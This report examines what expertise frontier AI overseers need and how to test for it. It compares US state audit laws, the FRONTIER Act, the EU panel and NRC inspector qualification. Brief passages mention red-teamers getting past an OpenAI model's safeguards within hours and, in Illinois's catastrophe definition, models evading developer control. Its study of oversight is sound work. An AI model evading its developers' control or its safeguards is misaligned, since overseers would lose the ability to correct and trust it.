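# What expertise overseers of frontier AI need, and how to test for it

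## Who oversees frontier AI and how good oversight is measured

In frontier AI oversight, outsiders check the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. A model is a program that a company trains by running very large amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers until the network can write, reason and operate software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. Recent US laws use a proxy that is easier to count, treating a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

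That proxy is already becoming less reliable. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that a law based on this number alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. Deciding which models need checking therefore already takes some expertise.

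A developer's own interest in safety can fall short of the public's, which is one reason to use outside overseers. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, points out that developers may impose severe and unpredictable harm on people who never agreed to it. Publishing more information only partly helps, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outside assessment can also reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, though the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend.

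Oversight here means overseeing companies and their models. It differs from a user checking a chatbot's answer before relying on it, which people often also call "human oversight."

### Four kinds of overseer

Government testing institutes examine models, usually before release and with the developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in yearly funding and access to leading models before their public release. Its testers try to break a model's safeguards and report what they find to the company, which attempts a repair. The institute has no regulatory power to order one, and its researchers do not learn how companies train the top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute itself describes its access to companies' development approaches as privileged, which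 seems at odds with the Times report. Britain's AI minister defended voluntary participation in August but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs on about $10 million a year. In May 2026 it agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

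Regulators can compel developers to provide what an institute has to request. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models and fine it. The Commission's AI Office does this work for general-purpose models. Outside AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, comparable to the numbers in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They call this a rough first approximation.

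An auditor is a private body that checks a company against a stated standard. New US state audit laws are starting to shape the market for audits. The nonprofit METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Auditors may next work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

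Expert panels advise the bodies that hold legal power. The European Commission appoints the 60 members of the EU's Scientific Panel, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to classify and evaluate models. They can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for a model provider or hold a contract with one during their term.

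All these bodies draw on a small pool of people. At least six members of the EU panel are authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the British institute's advisory board. The British institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

### Knowledge, independence and experience

Arguments about who should do this work usually concern three qualities. Technical knowledge means understanding what is being overseen, such as how developers train and test AI models or how a reactor works. Independence means having no financial, career or political ties that would reward an overseer for a particular finding. Institutional experience means practice in overseeing, such as knowing which documents to request from a reluctant firm or how to write a finding that holds up when challenged.

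Stein and colleagues instead list independence, competence, resources and access as what auditors need, with "competence" covering both skills and experience. Those two are worth separating because an engineer may have trained models for ten years without ever inspecting a company, while a veteran bank examiner may not know how to test a model. Resources and access are circumstances of the overseer more than qualities, but lacking either can make the rest useless. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers could not follow most of the reasoning behind them.

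An oversight body can have one quality and lack another. The NRC has decades of practice in inspection but no special knowledge of AI models. The British institute has recruited heavily from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services, but it dates only from November 2023. A developer's own safety staff may know its models better than anyone outside, but they answer to the company's management. The American centre's political independence is in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

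Overseers can also have a quality at one level, such as the individual, and lack it at another, such as the organisation. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The sale secured his own financial independence but does not affect whether the government above the institute wants to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR's rules apply to the organisation. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though it does use large numbers of free tokens (credit for running their models) from those companies. Knowledge is often spread across a team, because few people understand model evaluation, computer security and corporate governance equally well. Where a single auditor cannot cover all three, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia.

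Organisations keep some of their experience in manuals, training and files, which can outlast the people who made them, but they still lose experience through turnover. The American centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

### Measuring whether oversight works

Determining which quality matters most requires a measure of good oversight. Stein and colleagues compared audit regimes across nine industries, but state that they did not measure effectiveness directly. They assumed that oversight works when the type of auditor fits the industry's risks. This assumption is reasonable, but it leaves open which quality matters most.

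Accidents and failures are the outcomes people care about, but they are too rare to be a good measure of oversight. Suppose that weak oversight leaves each site with a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, and that good oversight halves it. Over 100 site-years, the chance of no accident at all is 37% under weak oversight and 61% under good oversight, so a clean record is only weak evidence that oversight is good. Accidents also have causes that even a good overseer cannot control, including gaps in the law. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the reach of regulation.

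Counting the defects that overseers report gives far more data, but the count depends on both how many defects a site has and how many of them the inspector finds. Suppose two sites each contain 10 defects, and the inspector at the first records 8 while the inspector at the second records 4. The second site would look cleaner on the record because its inspector missed more defects.

We can tell the possibilities apart with two rates. The detection rate is the share of real defects an overseer finds, here 80% for the stronger inspector and 40% for the weaker one. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items an overseer wrongly reports as defective. If each site has 10 defective items and 90 sound ones, the weaker inspector could also reach a total of 8 by finding 4 real defects and wrongly reporting 4 sound items, a false alarm rate of about 4%.

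| Real defects at the site | Detection rate | False alarms | Defects on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 80% | 0 | 4 |

To calculate either rate, someone has to know the true number of defects, and at a working site nobody does.

The NRC had this problem on a large scale. Its inspectors recorded 152.6 violations per reactor at 21 reactors in the western United States and 57.1 at 33 reactors in the Southeast, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Finds Inconsistency in U.S. Nuclear Plants' Safety* (2013). The Midwest and Northeast averaged 131.2 and 96.8. The figures came from a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, which recommended that the NRC look into the gap. In a later analysis, the NRC confirmed that its regions applied some inspection guidance differently.

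This shows that the counts reflected the inspectors as well as the reactors, but not whether inspectors in the West were too strict or those in the Southeast too lax. The findings were also less serious than the totals suggest, since the NRC (2013) described them as having very low safety significance. CBS News reported that the regions varied less in their higher-level violations. This may be because inspectors have more discretion over minor matters than serious ones.

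The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team, the group that simulates attacks, got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. A shorter time might mean weaker safeguards or a more skilled red team.

Comparing two inspectors' findings from the same site partly solves the problem. Suppose a site has 10 defects. One inspector finds 8 and another, working separately, finds 4, with 3 appearing on both lists. The first inspector caught 3 of the second's 4, which suggests a detection rate of about 75% and a total of 8 ÷ 0.75, or roughly 11. But this estimate depends on the two inspectors missing things independently. If they had the same training and notice only the same obvious faults, all 4 of the second inspector's findings may be on the first's list. The method then gives a total of 8, which leaves out the 2 defects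 that both missed.

High agreement can therefore mean that inspectors are missing the same problems, since two inspectors who pass everything agree perfectly. The NRC's analysts proposed standardised training to make low-level findings more predictable. Such training would make findings more consistent across regions whether it taught inspectors to notice more problems or to overlook the same ones.

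A last measure is whether a finding holds up later, on appeal, on re-inspection or against new evidence. This measure is biased because firms have reason to contest findings against them but not clean reports, so corrections expose false alarms much more readily than missed defects. Corrections also require that somebody can see the original work, and the American centre has removed most chances of outside correction by no longer publishing its research. With AI, a later contradiction may not mean the original finding was wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system.

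### Measuring whether a selection test works

The same difficulties apply to hiring. Researchers judge a selection test by giving it to candidates and comparing the scores with how well people later do the job. The correlation between the two is the test's validity coefficient. It is 0 if scores and later performance have no linear relationship, 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line, and negative if high scorers tend to do worse.

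An employer, however, can observe job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired the high scorers, their scores lie close together, and small differences in score have little chance to show up as differences in work. This is range restriction: the weakening of a correlation when researchers measure it only among people already selected on the trait. If R is the correlation among all candidates, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those selected divided by the spread among all candidates, then the correlation that researchers will observe is

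r = R·u / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

With R = 0.5 and u = 0.5, the top line is 0.25 and the bottom line is √0.8125, or about 0.90, so the observed correlation is about 0.28. The correlation makes a fairly good test look mediocre only because the employer has already used the test to select people.

Researchers can solve the formula for R if they know u, the relation between score and performance is a straight line, and performance scatters equally about that line at all scores. They often have to guess u, which can make their estimate of R wrong. For example, if R is 0.5 and the true u is 0.8, the observed correlation will be 0.42, but a researcher who assumes that u is 0.5 will estimate R as 0.68.

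AI oversight is an extreme case of range restriction. At an institute that hires mostly people who can already evaluate advanced models, technical knowledge may correlate only weakly with performance even if it is essential, because few people without it were hired. Small samples also make the correlation hard to estimate precisely. In a group of 100 overseers, an observed correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.45.

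Neither the formula nor a larger sample can correct a bad measure of performance. Suppose an agency rates its inspectors by the number of defects they record, and sends the recruits with the best test scores to its most troubled sites. The high scorers will record more defects, whether or not they detect a larger share of the defects present.

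## What AI laws and institutes require of their overseers

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit AI developers, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would license some of these auditors nationally. The laws and the bill all call for expertise, but none specifies a degree, an exam or a number of years in the field.

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. The requirement in its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier models but don't require an audit.

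California's two new laws regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. The governor signed both on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. After that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 creates the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the agency designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must write the criteria by January 1, 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

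The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

The bill is still far from becoming law. As of early September, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) was its referral to two House committees on July 23. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to block. The bill might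 not block AB 1405 and SB 813, since they mainly put duties on auditors.

The EU selects individuals for its Scientific Panel, whose members the European Commission appointed in June 2026.

| Law or body | Knowledge required | Proof | Who judges | Forbidden ties | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Competence to audit, including experience of employing frontier safety experts | None specified | The developer, when it hires the auditor | A financial interest on either side; pay that depends on the result | Yearly audit, with no limit on rehiring |
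| California SB 813 | Ability to assess AI risks; staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | Application with qualifications and methods | Government Operations Agency | Dependence on the assessed company; pay that depends on the result | No fixed term |
| California AB 1405 | A team with the skills the audit needs | Registration with methods and any certifications | The auditor itself; the agency if someone complains | Interests that impair independence; some recent jobs at the company | No limit, with a yearly fee |
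| FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Staff and methods adequate to assess catastrophic risk | Application with a detailed plan and staff qualifications | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Ties that compromise independence from the AI industry | No fixed term in the bill |
| EU Scientific Panel | AI expertise, with a doctorate or equivalent experience | Individual application | European Commission | A job or contract with a model provider | Two years, renewable |

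### What overseers have to know

The knowledge an overseer needs depends on the question it has to answer. In Illinois, the auditor must decide whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires the developer to follow the safety framework it wrote. The framework must explain how the developer identifies models that could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

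Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. An experienced auditor with no scientific training could confirm that the company ran the test before release. Judging whether the test would have caught a dangerous model takes knowledge of both biology and AI. Illinois clearly requires auditors to check that the company kept its promise, but it is less clear how closely they must examine the test's quality.

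The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have the harder job of assessing whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. They would have to report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that new information had overturned an earlier finding of acceptable risk. An IVO would need to know what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how both are changing, and checking the company's records would be only a small part of its work.

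### How overseers prove their competence

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not list what would demonstrate it. It specifies only experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as a requirement that the auditor have such expertise, but the law's wording is weaker. An accounting firm that once hired a safety researcher could point to that experience even if the researcher had no part in the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, but not their qualifications.

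AB 1405 is better on this point because its requirements cover the people doing the work, who must collectively have the knowledge and skills that the audit requires, including any specialised expertise. A firm could therefore combine a computer security specialist with an experienced corporate auditor, much as Brundage and colleagues suggested. But the firm itself decides whether its team is good enough. To register, it supplies a description of up to 500 words, any relevant certifications it holds and an operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement, and may add standards of competence later.

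Under the text of the law published by CalMatters, licensed accountants count as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they comply with their profession's own standards. Those standards require competence, so an accountant who knows nothing about AI could not properly accept the work. But while an accountancy licence is evidence of training in audits and professional ethics, it is not evidence that the holder understands AI models.

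Under SB 813, would-be IVOs will have to submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents the agency can use to verify their applications. The agency must consider whether an applicant employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise." The law leaves the agency to define "sufficient," with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will probably know the most about how frontier models work, but their employers could benefit from lenient criteria.

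The FRONTIER Act would require more detail. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who will conduct assessments. The government could license the applicant only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules, which is little time to decide what qualifications are adequate in a field this new.

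The bill would also require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. This is a sensible incentive, but serious failures are rare, so a weak IVO could keep its licence for years. The provision that lets the government order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings may be more useful. Neither the bill nor the state laws require a known-answer test, in which overseers examine items whose defects the organisers already know.

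A public authority examines the credentials of each person for the EU panel. The Commission's call for applicants asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and the AI Act requires current expertise in AI. A doctorate is good evidence that someone can do research in a field, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a company's safety report leaves something out. The Commission may also have to pass over a stronger candidate to meet national quotas.

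Government testing bodies judge competence through ordinary hiring, where pay limits whom they can attract. In 2025 the British institute advertised most of its technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including an allowance for technical skills. The EU's AI Office has hired technology specialists as contract agents, temporary staff on the EU's standard pay scales, which probably gives it less room to compete with offers from AI companies.

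### Who decides whether an overseer is qualified

In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor without prior approval from any public body, and it has an interest in choosing an undemanding one. Levi and colleagues report that the attorney general can afterwards seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have the required audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general might argue that an audit by an unqualified firm does not count, but would then have to show that the firm was unqualified under a law that barely defines "qualified".

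California's proposal for who should judge AI changed several times. An early version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year periods, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission, with two seats for AI businesses, one for an academic with experience of AI safety research, and one each for civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general.

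The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could have enough expertise to evaluate standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft the standards. The final law kept the working groups but dropped the commission, leaving the decisions to the Government Operations Agency.

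This answers the complaint about seven people, but it does not ensure that anyone at the agency can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The law requires the agency to consult outsiders "as appropriate," but not to hire AI specialists. The agency expects AB 1405 alone to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure is about equal to the federal testing centre's whole budget. The costs the agency lists are mostly administrative, such as building the registration system and handling complaints.

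As the bill changed, the effect of a bad designation also shrank. An early version of SB 813 gave developers a defence in court if a designated body had certified their model. Under a later version, courts would presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could try to rebut this. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Other states have also given frontier AI oversight duties to agencies whose experience is in other fields. New York placed its frontier AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois sends incident reports and redacted audits to its emergency management and homeland security agency and to the attorney general. New York's department knows how to examine reluctant firms but will have to acquire most of its knowledge of AI.

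In Congress, a June 2026 draft by the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have had the federal testing centre license IVOs. The bill they introduced in July gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on issuing and revoking licences. The panels could supply technical knowledge, but a political appointee would still make the decision, which raises the same concern as the testing centre's ties to the White House.

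### Which ties the rules forbid

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. SB 813 has the same rule on payment and also requires the agency to consider whether an IVO is free from the assessed company's control. These rules prevent shareholdings and success fees, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year, which may be the strongest financial pressure on a firm with only a few possible clients.

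The first version of AB 1405, from February 2025, barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing an audit of it. A later 2025 version also barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The rule on future jobs explicitly overrode California's general protection of people's freedom to change employers.

The Senate replaced both bars in August 2026. The final law forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they take part in the audit, but it drops the 12-month wait afterwards. An auditor could therefore negotiate and accept a job as soon as the audit ends, and the hope of an offer could influence the audit even if nobody mentions one until then.

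The final version narrowed the bar on former employees. It now applies only to people whose job at the company in the past 12 months involved material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. Someone who recently ran a developer's safety tests could not audit those tests, but a former colleague from an unrelated team could. This excludes the people most likely to be judging their own work while letting auditors recruit others who know the company. The final version also added a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, and it forbids auditors to evaluate systems they designed or operated for the company.

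Accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards instead, so two people on similar audits may face different restrictions.

The state laws mainly concern an auditor's ties to the company under review, so an auditor that earns most of its income from one frontier developer could still audit a rival. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole and to report its sources of funding and revenue. Read strictly, the independence requirement could exclude almost every IVO, since the developers being assessed would hire the IVOs and presumably pay them. The government would have to specify in its rules which payments are acceptable.

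According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding in June 2026 so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. None of these laws adopts that idea. The EU bans its panel members from holding jobs or contracts with model providers, which keeps them from relying on providers as clients. Members must also publicly declare their interests, so outsiders can look for ties that the Commission has missed.

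### How long overseers serve

Of the examples here, only the EU sets a term for members, so the Commission can replace them every two years without having to show that they did anything wrong. The term is renewable, so good members can stay long enough to learn the job.

The US rules have no equivalent. A developer in Illinois could hire the same firm every year indefinitely, and neither California law requires firms or their staff to rotate. California's IVOs will report each year on changes to their methods, governance and funding, and the agency must develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Removing an IVO would therefore probably require showing that something was wrong with it. The early version of SB 813 would have made each IVO reapply every three years. Long service lets an auditor learn how a company works, which may matter for firms as complicated as frontier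 developers, but it also gives the auditor more time to grow comfortable with the people it is checking.

### Whether there are standards to apply

Business groups object that these laws rely on a profession that barely exists. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, and wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to hold certifications of expertise and to face legal consequences for negligence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar argument and preferred impact assessments, in which companies examine the effects of their own systems.

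Part of this objection is a reason to pass such laws. If auditors have no rules of conduct, a law that forbids conflicts of interest and sets up a complaints system helps fill the gap. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that backed AB 1405, argued that people will enter a new market when demand appears, and that the state can help them do so.

The complaint about technical standards is harder to answer. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," and AB 1405 requires widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available." Neither phrase helps an auditor decide how much testing is enough to conclude that a model cannot help someone build a weapon. The Chamber also wants legal accountability, but the FRONTIER Act would shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their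 wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

Standards bodies and evaluators have started to write rules. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes a company uses to control its AI work. It requires these organisations to ensure that their auditors are competent in both AI and auditing management systems. Such auditors would suit much of the Illinois audit, which examines internal controls. But an auditor could meet this standard without being able to test a frontier model, and a company with an orderly management system can still release a dangerous model.

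AEF-1, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, deals more directly with testing models. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, mainly on access, independence and transparency. These conditions help a competent evaluator do good work, but meeting them does not show that an evaluator is competent.

For now, the shortage of qualified auditors may matter more than the shortage of standards. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to significantly limit the pool of auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm advises developers to start looking now and to consider cybersecurity auditors who could learn about frontier models before 2028. California will give those auditors little help, because its criteria for IVOs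 are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement begins and its registry may not open until a year later.

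## How nuclear regulators train and qualify inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies most of what the AI laws leave open. Its rules for how reactor inspectors qualify are in Inspection Manual Chapter 1245, an internal rulebook that it can revise without new legislation. The current version, *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), gives staff 24 months to complete the programme. Vague wording in an AI law may therefore matter less if the agency applying it knows enough to write the details itself.

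The NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) divides the training into four areas: the law and the agency's processes, technical expertise, regulatory practice, and personal and interpersonal effectiveness. Much of the non-technical training covers institutional experience, which the NRC tries to teach instead of waiting for recruits to pick it up. Recruits also study objectivity, but the NRC protects independence mainly through rules on conduct and postings.

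Resident inspectors are based at a plant. Applicants for these jobs have come from the federal government's general engineering series, which normally requires an engineering degree or equivalent training. The jobs are hard to fill. In a written vote, Commissioner Hanson suggested also considering physical scientists while keeping the training as rigorous as before (*Notation Vote Response Sheet*, 2025). The Commission then told staff to look beyond engineering.

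### From recruit to qualified inspector

| Stage | What it tests | Who signs it off | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic level | Understanding of the agency, the inspector's role and the technology | Immediate supervisor | Several months |
| General proficiency | Inspection methods, teamwork and communication | Supervisor or a knowledgeable delegate | Within the 24 months |
| Technical proficiency | Knowledge and skills in one specialty | Supervisor or a knowledgeable delegate | Within the 24 months, often alongside general proficiency |
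| Qualification board | Ability to apply the training to field situations | At least three board members, who make a recommendation | About two hours |
| Full qualification | No further test | Regional administrator or headquarters office director | After the board |

An engineer who joins one of the NRC's regional offices to inspect reactor operations starts with the NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025), a workbook with 27 numbered study topics and six on-the-job activities. The topics include enforcement, professional conduct and handling allegations of wrongdoing. The NRC expects the first topic, its history and organisation, to take 11 hours. The engineer also tours a control room with a qualified inspector, attends or reviews a plant's daily planning meeting and practises documenting findings. After each activity, the engineer discusses the material with the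 supervisor, who signs a card.

Some courses end in a written exam, usually with a pass mark of 70%. Recruits who fail can study the material they got wrong and take that part again. Recruits pass courses that have no exam by attending in full and completing the class activities.

Basic certification allows the engineer to carry out limited inspections under detailed supervision, but not to reach conclusions independently or speak for the agency. The engineer then works through two more journals. The general proficiency journal covers skills every inspector needs, such as interviewing plant staff and finding the root cause of a failure. The technical proficiency journal covers one specialty, such as operations, fire protection, radiation protection or cybersecurity.

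Operations inspectors also have to learn the reactor design at their assigned site. If they move to a site with a different design, they have up to two years to complete the training for it, so their expertise may not match the site at first. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former NRC instructor recalls teaching boiling water reactors to a student with 30 years of experience of pressurized water reactors, the other main US type. Another student did well in the boiling water course, and the NRC promptly posted that student to a pressurized water plant. The article also cites a survey in which 19% of respondents did not feel that the NRC properly considered inspectors' expertise when assigning them to sites. An inspector can be highly qualified in general and still lack knowledge of a particular plant, though two anecdotes cannot show how common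 this is.

A recruit with relevant experience can skip parts of the programme. The recruit's branch chief decides which experience to accept in place of training and must record the reasons, and a division director can ask for an exam to check. The NRC also lets technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors help with inspections under a fully qualified inspector. An AI oversight body could bring in specialists the same way, without training each of them as an inspector.

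The last test is the qualification board. It includes at least one manager, and the candidate's own supervisor cannot chair it. The NRC tells members to describe situations and ask what the candidate would do, to ask few purely technical questions, and to avoid long tests of recall. For instance, a board could describe a pump that failed a test and ask whom the candidate would question and which requirements apply. This tests judgement better than a written exam would, but it does not test whether the candidate would notice the faulty pump.

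The board can recommend qualification, ask the candidate to look up a few answers first, or require further training and a second board, which must include at least one original member. If the board thinks more training would not help, it can recommend against a second attempt.

The people who examine reactor operators for their licences qualify differently. Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing (OL) Examiner Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023), a candidate gives a complete operating test while a certified chief examiner watches and assesses the candidate's performance, and no board is necessary. Watching someone do the job gives more direct evidence of competence than asking how they would do it, though a single test covers only a small part of the work.

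Inspectors lose their qualification unless they keep up with refresher training, and they may need extra training when the inspection programme changes. An earlier edition of the rules organised refresher training into cycles of 24 or 36 months, depending on the specialty. The NRC's Commission has since told staff to create a structured refresher programme for all regional inspectors. AI oversight would probably need shorter cycles, since models and testing methods change much faster than reactors.

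### The newer route for resident inspectors

In June 2025 the NRC added to Chapter 1245 a separate qualification route for resident inspectors. Two focus groups of high-performing senior residents and recently qualified residents helped design it by identifying the tasks essential to the job. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) requires only a few courses. Trainees mostly practise tasks with a mentor until they think they can do them alone. The mentor then watches them do the tasks and records either "met standards" or "not ready yet," with reasons.

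The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) describes three phases of training. In the first, which takes a few weeks, trainees learn to enter a plant safely, recognise an allegation and deal with the public. In the second, which takes several months, they review operators' logs, pick out items that might affect safety and complete parts of two or three standard inspections under observation.

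The branch chief, or someone the chief designates, then checks whether the trainee is ready to work at a site. The trainee leads a plant tour, prepares and conducts part of an inspection, and shows how to respond to signs of wrongdoing by plant employees or NRC staff. Those who pass become apprentices. They can carry out a resident inspector's basic daily duties alone while they learn the harder ones, such as interviewing staff, defending a finding and calming a hostile conversation with plant managers. They also practise judging how serious a problem is by talking through five to eight examples and writing up two to four.

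Candidates receive scenarios 30 to 45 days before the final assessment. They gather information, decide how to handle each issue and present their work to a board of at least three people. The board sessions usually total two to three hours. Each member assesses the candidate independently before the board discusses its recommendation, so one senior person is less likely to sway the others.

This route tests more of the actual job than the older one, but it depends heavily on mentors, who both teach and assess the trainees. A mentor may be reluctant to fail someone they have trained, and may pass on their own blind spots. The NRC gives mentors shared notes for each task to make their teaching and assessments more consistent. The final scenarios are also limited because candidates know that each one contains something to resolve, whereas at a working plant much of the difficulty is noticing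 that anything is wrong.

### Keeping resident inspectors independent

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at plants since 1978. They know their plant far better than visitors could, but they also see the same managers every day for years. Under current policy, the NRC assigns two residents to sites with one or two reactors and three to sites with three. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a resident can stay at one site for at most 10 years unless a senior official approves an extension. A promotion at the same site does not restart the 10 years.

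A resident can return to the same plant after at least four years in other assignments, but the regional administrator must document why. The reasons should take into account whether the inspector can remain objective and whether the plant's senior managers have changed. Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), residents at the most sensitive nuclear fuel facilities have the same 10-year limit but should not normally return to the same facility.

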